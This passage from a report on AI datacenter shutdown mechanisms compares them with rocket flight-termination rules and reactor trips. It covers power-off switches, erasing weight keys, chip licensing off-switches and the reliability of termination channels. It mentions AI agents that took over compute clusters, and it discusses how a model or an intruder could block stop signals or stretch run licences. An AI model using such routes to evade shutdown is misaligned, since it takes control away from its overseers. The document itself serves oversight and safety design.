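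The event of 22 July 2026 was more than twice as large. At 7:56 in the morning, a conductor pulled loose on another 230 kV line. Nearly 3,000 MW of datacenter demand moved to backup power, which raised the voltage on the grid. About a minute later, the higher voltage led roughly another 1,100 MW to leave the grid. PJM, the operator of the mid-Atlantic grid, puts the total at about 3,800 MW, the largest transfer it has experienced. The datacenters returned to the grid within 30 minutes, according to the utility Dominion Energy's preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026).

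*3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes how a switch, batteries and generators carry the load at such moments while the facility keeps computing. The two events are good evidence that this works across many sites without warning. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI compute, because the Virginia sites do a lot of ordinary internet and cloud work, and a site built for training may have less backup power. Neither event tested whether the sites could run for days on backup power.

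The events also show how a shutdown might affect other electricity users. When a large load suddenly disconnects, voltage and frequency rise until operators correct them. 404 Media reported that the 2026 event made the power flicker in homes from Washington to Chicago, although PJM said there were no significant effects on reliability. The drop in demand on the grid would be much the same whether a site switched to its generators or shut down completely.

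Stopping one 200 MW site should therefore be manageable. Stopping every datacenter in the region at once would be harder to manage, because the two main clusters in northern Virginia have peaks of about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW, or some 6,400 MW together if the peaks coincided. An authority ordering such a broad stop would be wise to warn the grid operator and stagger the shutdowns by minutes, unless the delay was too dangerous. Restarting would need similar care, since NERC warns that a sudden return of large loads can also cause problems.

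### Emergency power-off

Many computer rooms already have an emergency power-off, often a button near the exit, that disconnects the computing equipment from its power supply, including backup batteries. Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that most US states adopt in some form, calls for a way to disconnect the equipment in the whole room or a designated zone, along with its dedicated cooling and ventilation. If the room has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the system must also disconnect the UPS battery from the equipment it supplies. This protects staff and firefighters from equipment that would otherwise stay live after grid power is cut.

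Not every datacenter has this disconnect. Article 645 allows more flexible wiring if designers meet several conditions, including installing the disconnect. Designers who follow the code's ordinary wiring rules can leave it out, and many operators prefer to, because one mistaken press can shut down a room full of customers' machines. The code also lets some critical facilities replace the usual controls by the exits with approved shutdown procedures and trained staff who are always on duty.

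*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutting down AI systems contained in datacenters "relatively technically straightforward". That is fair if the operator cooperates and the site has an emergency power-off switch. The switch is quick and familiar, and electricians can restore power after checking the equipment. The servers lose the data in their working memory, and the sudden stop may cause some hardware failures, but most of the site should survive.

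An emergency power-off still falls well short of a flight termination system. It usually covers one room or zone, while a large site has many. Someone on site has to press the button, and people on site can also reset it. To make it a termination system, engineers would have to link the rooms, provide two independent strings and give an outside authority a secure way to send the shutdown command.

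The authority would also need to keep the power off. Electricians padlock breakers in the off position so that nobody can turn on a circuit while someone is working on it. An official could lock a datacenter's breakers in the same way until an investigation ended. The locks would work against an operator that might be tempted to restart early, but they would not hold for long against an armed group that had taken over the building.

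### Erasing the keys

If a company encrypts its stored weights, nobody can read them without a key, a short secret number. Erasing every copy of the key makes the weights unreadable in seconds, even if they fill many drives. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recognises this method, called cryptographic erase, as a way to clear storage devices. The method fails if someone kept another copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the weights.

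It also does not stop a model that is already running. Accelerators normally compute with decrypted weights, which stay in memory while the power is on. The operator would also have to cut the power. Anyone who then took over the site would have working chips but no readable copy of the model.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to encrypt weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them, which would make stolen files useless on other hardware. But someone who can physically attack existing chips might be able to extract their keys, so manufacturers would need to harden the chips considerably.

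The company can decide in advance whether erasure will be reversible. If an outside body keeps a spare key, the company can recover the model after a false alarm, and investigators can examine it after a real one. If nobody has a spare, a false trigger could destroy the results of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The spare key is a target for thieves, but several organisations could each hold part of it, so that none could unlock the weights alone.

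For a site at risk of seizure, erasing the local encryption keys while keeping a backup, split into parts, elsewhere seems better than relying on hardware destruction alone. Attackers could still run other models on the seized chips, but they would not get the most valuable model from the site's drives.

### Disabling or destroying the chips

A manufacturer could design accelerators with a permanent lock, so that a chip would never run again after it received a properly signed command. This would count as destruct even though the chip would look undamaged. The command would have to arrive before the power was cut, because the chips would need power to receive and process it. Someone who stole the signing key could also permanently disable every chip that accepted commands signed with it, perhaps in hundreds of buildings. An expiring usage licence would be a less drastic way to stop stolen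 chips, because the issuer could renew it if the owner got them back.

Scher and Thiergart discuss a more limited destruct device, an enclosure that could destroy an AI chip if it detected tampering. Inside the enclosure, a secure processor attached to the chip would enforce agreed rules. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the processor system in less than two years, and then add it to existing chips. The enclosure would protect the rules on that chip but would not serve as an emergency switch for the whole datacenter.

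Chips can also be destroyed in an orderly way. Companies routinely shred old storage drives, and a government could dismantle a datacenter and have its accelerators crushed under supervision. That might take days or weeks, which would be fast enough to carry out a treaty but far too slow during an attack. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let countries keep using AI chips under monitoring and mentions destroying existing chips only as an alternative.

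An emergency destruct system would have to work within seconds or minutes, without time to move the hardware somewhere safe.

### Is irreversible action worth it?

The case for irreversible action is strongest after a seizure, because an army that captures a datacenter has time to replace locked breakers, bring in generators and force the staff to help. Erasing the encryption keys keeps the army from using the stored model, but not the computing power. Licences and other locks in the chips might keep it from using either, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

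Destroying the accelerators might also protect staff, because an attacker gains nothing by threatening engineers to restart hardware that nobody can restart. But an attacker who knows about the destruct system has a reason to act before anyone can trigger it, and might instead threaten the people authorized to do so. A saboteur could hurt the company just by causing a false trigger.

The danger to people inside the building is a serious objection to burning or blowing up chips. Burning circuit boards, plastics and lithium-ion batteries can release toxic smoke, and the staff who would need to escape might also be the ones dealing with the emergency. A battery fire at a South Korean government datacenter in Daejeon in September 2025 took most of a day to put out and knocked hundreds of public services offline. That fire was an accident in a battery room, so it is weak evidence of how a purpose-built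 device would behave, but it does show how far the harm from a datacenter fire can spread. Disabling chips electronically would avoid most of this danger, which makes it easier to defend.

Other customers may also lose machines unrelated to the incident. Colgan and colleagues consider an AI agent running on leased machines in a colocation datacenter, where many companies share a building. Cutting the building's power would interrupt all of them, but destroying the building would leave them without hardware for months. Scher and Thiergart recommend separate datacenters for AI, partly so that enforcement doesn't affect other computing. This would reduce the harm to other customers, but not the cost of replacing the accelerators.

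Destroying hardware can also destroy evidence. METR could not have investigated the July 2026 break-in without records of what the agents did. A power cut erases working memory but leaves stored logs intact. Any site with a destruct system should therefore continuously copy its logs to another location, although the last few seconds of logs might still be lost.

The cost also affects whether anyone would use the system in time. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff decided against stopping a test run that they could have restarted later. Officials would probably demand much stronger evidence before ruining billions of dollars' worth of accelerators, and a dangerous model could spread while they gathered it. They can order a reversible stop while they are still unsure, so it is more useful in most emergencies even though it is easier to undo.

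If a model has escaped its operator's control, cutting the network and then the power downstream of the backup batteries achieves as much inside the building as destroying the chips, at a small fraction of the cost. The same applies to an intruder, as long as the operator still controls the site. An operator that refuses a lawful order is harder to deal with, but guards and locked breakers can keep the machines off if the authorities have access. The only strong argument for destroying the chips is therefore the risk of seizure by a capable adversary. Even then, the first choice should be to remove the keys and disable the chips electronically.

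A search of research preprints found no plans by any operator or government to install destruct devices for AI hardware. This is only weak evidence that no such plans exist, because the search did not cover news reports, company documents or government contracts, and anyone planning such a system might keep it secret.

Chip manufacturing has a related precedent. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. This addresses the risk of seizure without the need to blow up the machines.

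## What should happen when the signal is lost

Suppose a termination authority has a private line to a datacenter, and the line goes dead. An excavator may have cut it by accident, or someone on the site may have unplugged it to block an order to stop. The equipment at the datacenter's end detects the same loss of signal in both cases, so its designers have to decide in advance whether the machines keep running or stop.

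### Two systems that can fail

A fail-safe datacenter stops when it loses power, a signal or a part, while a fail-operational one keeps computing. The term "fail-safe" can mislead when applied to the termination system, because if a faulty termination system merely switches itself off, nobody can stop the datacenter. A fail-safe termination system has to stop the datacenter as it fails.

A datacenter should stop when a fault would leave people unable to stop it later. Stopping it for every fault would be too broad a rule. For example, forcing the Virginia datacenters to stop when they left the grid in July 2026 would have protected nobody, because a model is no more dangerous on generator power than on grid power. The termination system should keep working through faults, which matches the rocket rules on duplicate strings and fuses.

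RCC 319-25 takes much the same approach to rockets. Its fail-safe option automatically ends a flight after specific failures that could otherwise leave the range unable to end it.

The choice also affects the operator's incentive to keep the termination system working. If the datacenter keeps running when the system fails, the operator pays for a second string that protects the public. If the datacenter stops, every such failure costs the operator money, which gives it a reason of its own to install a second string and keep both in repair, but also a stronger motive to bypass the system altogether.

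### Signals to stop and permissions to run

A datacenter can be designed to stop computing when it receives a stop signal, or when its permission to run expires without being renewed. Both designs work while the signal line is intact. If someone cuts the line, a datacenter that waits for a stop signal keeps running, perhaps for months before anyone notices the fault. With the other design, the machines stop when the last permission expires, and customers notice the outage very quickly.

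If the machines run until they receive a stop signal, an attacker can keep them running by blocking that signal. If they run only while they receive permission, the attacker has to forge the permission, which is harder. But requiring permission also makes sabotage easier, because a saboteur can shut the machines down by blocking the permission instead of forging a stop signal.

Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, designed a stop signal for a single chip, sent as a 64-byte message from a trusted monitor outside it. A circuit on the chip checks the message using a stored secret key and a counter that prevents old messages from being reused, then disables or slows the computing. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond. The circuit has no software interface through which a model could bypass it, but the message still has to reach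 it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, acknowledge that a model or a hostile person may try to intercept or block an external trigger.

A stop signal suits a chip whose location is known and whose owner keeps it connected, but it is much less useful against thieves. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places. Petrie's design therefore uses run permissions, which a chip must have to operate.

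Software can combine a stop command with access that expires on its own. According to Axios, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. If those credentials also expired every hour, the agent would lose its access even if the stop command never arrived.

### When a rocket loses its radio link

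RCC 319-25 describes fail-safes for two kinds of loss, one of which is a lost radio link. The receiver on the rocket monitors a particular tone or message from the ground. If it detects none for longer than a preset time, it issues the arm and terminate commands itself. The standard bases this delay on the vehicle's performance and gives no single figure. If the signal returns in time, the timer resets. Newer receivers need only one valid command to reset it, while older ones need the signal to stay present for at least 10 milliseconds.

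The fail-safe for lost power has to act much faster, because a flat battery could disable the FTS itself. It must trigger while the voltage is still high enough for every FTS component on the same supply, and in half the time that the component can survive without proper power. An autonomous flight termination unit that can withstand a dropout of only one millisecond needs a fail-safe that acts after half a millisecond. Newer radio receivers wait 10 to 20 milliseconds so that a momentary dip does not end the flight.

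The delays can differ because a rocket that has lost its radio link can still end its own flight seconds later, but one that has lost power may not be able to. A datacenter could follow the same logic. A termination controller with a failing battery should open the breakers while it still can. If the controller loses its line to the termination authority, there is time for repairs as long as the controller is working and its timer keeps running.

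The crew cannot enable the fail-safe until just before or shortly after the rocket first moves, so that a loose cable on the pad does not set off a destruct charge near people. If they enable it before the rocket moves, they must have a way to disable it. The fail-safe stays enabled even if the enabling signal disappears. Designers can connect two fail-safes so that neither acts unless both detect a loss, which is a simple form of voting.

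A fail-safe lets the launch company use less rigorously tested parts elsewhere. If a battery failure ends the flight, it no longer leaves an uncontrollable rocket in the air. The company must show that the arrangement protects people on the ground, estimate how often it will end a good flight, and accept the risk to its mission. The fail-safe circuit itself must still be rigorously tested. A datacenter operator could also use ordinary network equipment to carry run permissions, since a broken router would only cause a stop, and spend its money on the few parts that detect a missing permission.

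Those parts have to detect when a link only appears to be working. For aircraft and similar vehicles with a separate control link, RCC 319-25 warns designers to look for faults that would stop the equipment from detecting the loss of a valid signal. In a datacenter, a device that kept repeating an old permission would create the same problem.

An autonomous flight termination system has no command link, but it depends on tracking data. RCC 319-25 calls for at least two independent tracking sources, with no dropout longer than three seconds. It also suggests a separate circuit that ends the flight if the onboard processors stop working normally.

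People can also follow a loss-of-signal rule, as safety officials did when they ended Rocket Lab's 2017 flight. The rule worked as intended, even though the trigger was false.

### Reactors and refineries

Nuclear engineers have used run permissions for decades. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnetic mechanisms hold the control rods above the core. Cutting their power drops the rods, which stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. The power passes through trip breakers, and the protection system keeps each breaker closed by supplying current to a coil. A broken wire, a dead power supply or a deliberate trip interrupts that current and opens the breaker. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip".

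A system designed to shut down when it loses current can still fail. On 25 February 1983, at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the protection system cut the current to the coils in both trip breakers, but the breakers stayed closed because the mechanisms that should have released them had stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The manual switch also sent current to a second coil, called a shunt trip, which forced the breakers open. US regulators then had plants with similar breakers connect the automatic system to the shunt trip as well.

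A datacenter's breakers could have both kinds of coil. Emergency power-off buttons often work through a shunt trip alone, so the button may not work if the control supply is dead. A coil that opens the breaker when it loses current would cover that fault, and the shunt trip would provide a second way to open the breaker if that coil's mechanism stuck.

Reactor designers want a failure to stop the chain reaction but not the cooling, because the fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling their fuel. A datacenter is easier to stop safely because accelerators stop producing heat when they lose power. Its logs, fire protection and monitoring should still survive a shutdown.

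Feldgoise and colleagues cite refineries and chemical plants, where emergency shutdown is already standard. In a typical design, an electric current keeps air pressure on a fuel valve, and the pressure holds the valve open against a spring. When the current fails, the air escapes and the spring shuts the valve.

Plant engineers make exceptions where a false trigger would be dangerous. Many fire suppression systems release gas or water only when they receive current, because an accidental release can injure people or ruin equipment. Engineers monitor the wiring in these systems for breaks and provide backup power.

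A destruct system for AI chips would belong with these exceptions. If a lost signal triggered it, one cut cable could ruin 100,000 accelerators. RCC 319-25 allows a fail-safe to end a flight irrevocably because the alternative is a moving rocket that nobody can control. A datacenter can be shut down reversibly instead, and permanent damage should require a deliberate command.

Requiring a command to trigger destruct has a serious drawback. The best argument for destruct is the risk of seizure, and attackers who cut the site's lines would also block the command. Run permissions are more useful in that case, because the attackers would have to obtain new ones to keep the chips running.

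### Petrie's embedded off-switch

Petrie proposes building run permissions into the accelerator itself. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would sit throughout the chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data. Every block would follow the same steps:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip sends it out to the authoriser, the body that issues usage licences, probably through the chip's owner.
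2. The authoriser signs a licence for that particular number, using a private key that it keeps in its own secure equipment.
3. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has hardwired into the circuit.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

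The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, renewed twice a day for five years, the authoriser would sign about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new 128-bit number matches any earlier one is about one in 10²⁵.

The public key can check signatures but cannot create them, so the main version of the design keeps no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract. To unlock a chip, an attacker would also have to defeat most of its many blocks without damaging the logic they control. Petrie suggests mixing in blocks that use other types of cryptography, or none, in case one method has a flaw.

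The circuits would be small. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, so each block would have roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100, a datacenter accelerator from 2022.

With so many blocks, faults could cause false triggers. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance per year of halting by mistake, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance, and a site with 100,000 such chips would lose about 1,000 a year. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use but expects the usual methods for verifying chip designs to reduce the risk.

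The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a short power failure could become a long stop if the line to the authoriser was also down. An authority that controlled the breakers could use this by cutting the power briefly and then withholding new licences. The machines would stay off without anyone having to guard the breakers.

Because the allowance counts operations rather than hours, an operator that refused to stop could make it last longer by running more slowly. An amount that lasts 24 hours at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of the speed. That would ruin the schedule of a training run, but a finished model could keep working slowly. A limit in hours would need a clock that the operator could not tamper with.

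The design moves much of the risk to the authoriser's private keys. Someone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and every chip that accepted those keys could keep running when it should stop. If someone destroyed every copy, no chip could renew its licence, and the whole fleet would shut down permanently. Petrie recommends storing encrypted backups in several places, guarding the keys with special hardware, and giving different batches of chips different keys. Several organisations could also share control, so that none could sign a licence alone.

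These precautions can conflict. More backups make it harder to lose a key but give thieves more places to steal it from. Requiring more organisations to sign makes theft harder, but renewals stop if too many are offline.

### How long a licence should last

Suppose each chip can hold a 24-hour allowance and tops it up every six hours. While renewals continue, it always has 18 to 24 hours left. If the line fails just before a renewal, the chips can still run for 18 hours, so a shorter outage doesn't interrupt them. But if the authoriser wants to stop the chips by refusing to renew, it has to wait 18 to 24 hours.

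With a one-hour allowance renewed every 15 minutes, a deliberate stop takes only 45 to 60 minutes, but a 45-minute outage also begins to stop the whole fleet.

The table assumes chips running at full speed. Its last column assumes a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, where every block needs its own signature.

| Allowance | Renewed every | Outage at which chips start to stop | Time for a deliberate stop | Signatures needed per second |
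|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 45 to 60 minutes | About 11 million |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 hours | 18 to 24 hours | About 460,000 |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 6 to 7 days | About 120,000 |

The longest outage a fleet can withstand equals the shortest time in which refusing renewals can stop it. A longer allowance therefore lets the fleet run through longer outages but also delays a shutdown by refusal.

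Past incidents give reasons for both longer and shorter allowances. In October 2021, a faulty command during maintenance cut Facebook's datacenters off from the internet for about six hours, which would have exceeded a one-hour allowance but not a 24-hour one. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face took over several clusters in less than 13 hours, within a 24-hour allowance. Even a one-hour allowance would be too long to prevent the theft of weights, which can take only minutes.

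The best solution is to use a stop signal as well. While the line works, the authority can stop the chips in seconds. If someone blocks the signal, they block the renewals too, and the chips stop when their allowance runs out. The licence then only has to limit how long a blocked site can keep running, and a 24-hour allowance looks reasonable. RCC 319-25 similarly has a loss-of-link timer that works alongside the command to terminate and must never interfere with it.

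The chips should not need to contact the authoriser for each piece of work. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a slow online process that signs licences and a fast local one that enforces them, so a model can answer without the outside connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues for checking licences offline and renewing them when there is a connection or someone can deliver them physically. Petrie suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups, and prefers licences that last for days. A courier could renew a fleet's licences in time if they had 18 hours left, but probably not if they had 45 minutes.

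Each renewal also sends data out of the building. Petrie estimates about 10 kB of random numbers per chip, which would be consistent with roughly 600 blocks on each chip. With 10,000 blocks, it would be 160 kB per chip, or 16 GB for a site with 100,000 accelerators. Petrie notes that the owners of sites with no internet connection may worry about other information leaving by this route. Frequent renewals would increase that risk.

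A problem at the authoriser could affect every site at once. If thousands of licences expired within the same few minutes, the sudden fall in electricity demand could disturb the grid, as the Virginia disconnections did. Staggering renewal times across the fleet would make the chips stop gradually.

When a licence expires, the chips could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares licences to temporary passwords and allows for either result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance. At that speed, 100,000 accelerators would do the work of 1,000, and a task that normally took an agent an hour would take about four days. Staff could still inspect the machines, and customers could still retrieve their data. But a dangerous model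 would also keep running, so slowing the chips is a better response to an unexplained outage than to a confirmed emergency.

### From design to working chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch remains a proposal. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and put off-switches in the "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a related on-chip mechanism, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

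Forzani's thesis, dated six days after Ansari's review, went somewhat further with a circuit for receiving a stop signal. Forzani wrote the circuit in the code engineers use to specify chips, added it to two GPU designs, and verified that it accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. It would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. This is good evidence that the circuit can be small and correct, but the two designs are far simpler than a datacenter accelerator, and Forzani did not test licences or thousands of independent blocks.

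In July 2026, Ma and Forzani simulated controls that slow an NVIDIA A100 by restricting its on-chip memory. Cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80% on some operations. They argue that a full shutdown disrupts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. Slowing a model down instead would let an operator respond to weak evidence while investigators look into it.

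A version for existing chips might arrive sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed adding licences through an update to the firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. Petrie thought this could be done within a year on chips that already had certain common security features. The later paper concedes that such a system could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari notes that Intel already sells Intel On Demand, which unlocks chip features through licences. The commercial side of the idea is therefore familiar, but Intel's product does not have to withstand a government with physical access to the chip.

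No new mechanism would cover the accelerators already in use. For years, an authority would need other ways to stop them, such as control of the breakers.

### Chip makers' objections

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI accelerators, rejected built-in kill switches altogether in its 2025 *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It compares them to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after the sale. It also points out that its GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

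The security objection is strongest against stop signals. In a design like Forzani's, someone who obtained the secret key could switch chips off. Someone who stole a key from Petrie's authoriser could keep chips running but not stop them, because the design has no stop message. To cause a shutdown, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or block renewals for longer than the allowance lasts. Spreading the blocks across the chip also removes the single point of failure on the chip. But the authoriser could still become a single point of failure for the entire fleet, and dividing its keys among several organisations only reduces that risk.

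NVIDIA also cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to decrypt them, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The example is a fair warning about storing keys centrally. But a usage licence only has to control whether a chip runs, not give officials access to private messages. One of Petrie's design requirements is that the blocks must not leak data or alter computations, which outside experts would have to verify.

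Much of NVIDIA's statement is about controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. With a published licensing scheme, buyers could read the terms before they paid. Some US car lenders already fit devices that keep a car from starting if the borrower misses payments. But disclosure doesn't give the buyer control, and a customer who needs AI chips may have no real alternative if every manufacturer has to include the same mechanism.

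The risk to hospitals and radar is easier to reduce, because a rule could cover only accelerators for large AI datacenters. Some risk would remain, since a hospital may depend on software that runs in one of those datacenters. That is another reason to slow the chips or allow a long renewal period when the cause of a lost signal is unknown.

Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is political. Few governments will want to depend on chips that a foreign power can switch off. Researchers have suggested requiring several countries to agree before anyone disables a chip, but Ansari found no detailed design for this. NVIDIA has an obvious commercial interest in the objection, because it could lose foreign customers to other chipmakers, but the objection may still be right. A licensing scheme that drove buyers to unlicensed chips would leave more hardware outside anyone's control.

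NVIDIA has become more willing to track its chips. In late 2025 it described an optional monitoring service and repeated that its GPUs had no kill switches. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026), NVIDIA said on 30 November 2026 that non-US companies renting out its GPUs would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which shows where each chip is. The tool covered more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs by then.

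The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, had also raised doubts in March 2026, calling proposed chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirements, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could meet them. NVIDIA did not confirm this. Even if Foster is right, the conversation was about locating chips rather than shutting them down.

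Congress has also kept the two apart. Three chip measures were candidates for the annual defence bill in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), introduced in the House that June, proposed security checks for exported AI chips. It expressly does not direct the government to require features that may limit a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also exempts chips inside the United States, where a large share of frontier AI compute is located.

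Tracking could still supply part of what a licensing system needs, because a chip that regularly proves its identity and location to an outside service already has a channel for requesting a licence. To enforce the licence, the manufacturer would have to make the chip stop or slow down when it received no valid reply, a step NVIDIA has publicly ruled out.

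## The arithmetic of missed stops and false triggers

Giving a termination system more ways to act makes a missed stop less likely, but it also adds ways for the system to act by accident. The US rocket rules require a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. A datacenter would need separate numbers for missed stops and false triggers, because its termination system would stay armed for years and a mistake could cost billions of dollars.

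### What 0.999 at 95% confidence means

A system with a reliability of 0.999 fails about once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Engineers can only estimate that figure, so the rule also sets how strong their evidence must be. 95% confidence means that a system less reliable than 0.999 would have had at most a 5% chance of producing test results that good.

Suppose engineers tried to prove this by testing alone. If the true reliability is 0.999, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is 0.999ⁿ. The engineers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 0.05:

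n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

At one trial a day, this would take more than eight years, and a single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4,700. Real emergencies are too rare to provide enough trials. Both of Challenger's boosters responded to the destruct command in 1986, but two successes in two trials show only that reliability is at least 0.22 at the same confidence.

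The current rule, in the eCFR, applies the requirement separately to the rocket's equipment and the ground equipment. If each only just met it, a radio command that needed both would work about 99.8% of the time.

The Range Commanders Council considers the requirement met without 2,995 trials if the builder follows its design rules, tests the components thoroughly and tests the whole system before flight. An analysis based on how often each kind of part fails must also predict a reliability of at least 0.999. The prediction has to cover at least one and a half times the planned flight time and allow for wear from storage, transport and handling.

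This approach tests a few units very hard instead of testing thousands gently. If engineers just counted successes, three perfect results would prove a reliability of only 0.37. But surviving much worse heat and vibration than a component will meet in flight is stronger evidence than an ordinary success. The argument works well for parts that break under stress, but less well for mistakes in software or procedures, which extra heat and vibration may never reveal.

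Even after approving a system, the ranges require launch companies to review the flight data, normally within 60 days. Any failure or anomaly, including an unintended output, automatically suspends approval for later flights until the company has explained and corrected it.

A datacenter could measure the reliability of its reversible stops by counting failures in repeated tests, which rocket engineers can't do. A site with 1,000 identical circuit breakers could open each one three times a year. If none stuck, the 3,000 trials would be enough to show 0.999 reliability for that type of breaker. The tests would not show that the breakers would open if an intruder or a model were interfering with the controls.

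### A lower standard for less dangerous flights

The FAA has changed how reliable it expects a flight safety system to be on less dangerous flights. In 2019 it proposed a reliability of 0.975 at 95% confidence (Wilde, *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort*, 2019). Demonstrating that by trials alone would take 119 without a failure. The rule now in force gives no number for these flights. The FAA's draft guide of May 2025 uses 0.900, which would take 29 trials, and again accepts compliance with design and test rules in place of those trials. The FAA typically expects one to three units for qualification testing.

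The lower figure fits the less demanding standard's range of 0.001 to 0.01 expected casualties per foreseeable failure. A termination system that works nine times out of ten cuts expected casualties at the top of that range from 0.01 to about 0.001, the level at which the FAA no longer requires one. This calculation ignores any harm from the termination itself.

By the same reasoning, if an AI incident could injure 1,000 people, a termination system would need a reliability of 0.999999 to bring the average down to 0.001 injuries per incident. Proving that reliability through testing alone would take about three million trials. A termination system can therefore be only one of several protections against a very large harm.

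The casualty thresholds assume that the rocket has already failed. Wilde explains that estimates of how likely failure is are very uncertain, so leaving them out makes the analysis more dependable. Regulators could use the same method to decide which datacenters need a termination system, since nobody has good estimates of how often AI emergencies will occur. But they could not use it to decide how to respond to a particular alarm, because that depends on how likely the alarm is to be real.

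Lower standards also save money. The FAA expected that dropping or easing flight safety system requirements on certain launches would save the industry $52.6 million to $66.6 million over ten years, according to FreightWaves' *FAA eases regulations for commercial space transport*.

The FAA's draft defines reliability as both ending the flight when necessary and not ending it by mistake, so one number covers both errors. This definition would suit datacenters badly. At a datacenter with a destruct system, a missed stop and a false trigger would have very different consequences. The owner and the public would most need to know how likely each error is, which a combined figure would hide.

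### Two channels or three

A channel is a complete path from the sensor or receiver to the output that can signal a stop. Suppose each channel fails to respond 1% of the time, independently of the others.

Suppose each channel has a 0.01 chance of failing when a stop is needed, independently of the others. If either of two channels can stop the machines, a missed stop requires both to fail, and the chance is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. If both channels have to agree, one failure is enough to prevent the stop, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. If any two of three channels can trigger a stop, a missed stop requires at least two to fail, and the chance is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003.

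The same formulas apply in reverse to false triggers. If each channel has a 1% chance of calling for a stop by mistake over some period, the system least likely to miss a stop is the most likely to trigger falsely.

| Arrangement | Chance of a missed stop | Chance of a false trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Both of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
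| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The false-trigger figures for the last two rows assume that a mistaken signal persists for the whole period. If the period is a year and technicians clear each mistaken signal within a day, the chance that both channels in a pair signal a false stop at the same time falls from one in 10,000 a year to less than one in a million.

A rocket's two strings follow the "either of two" pattern, since each can end the flight. This pattern also makes sense for a reversible stop at a datacenter, where a false trigger wastes hours of work. A destruct system should require agreement, even though that makes a missed stop more likely. Two-of-three voting is a good compromise if the owner can afford a third channel. When one of the three is out of service, though, the designers must decide whether the remaining two have to agree.

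A full shutdown is harder at large sites because every power path must open. If a site has 1,000 paths, each with one breaker that opens 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them open is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. With two such breakers in series on each path, a path stays live only if both stick, which happens once in a million attempts. The chance of a complete shutdown then rises to 99.9%.

### When the channels fail together

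These calculations assume that channels fail independently. In practice, channels often share a power supply, a software version or a maintenance crew, so one event can disable several at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

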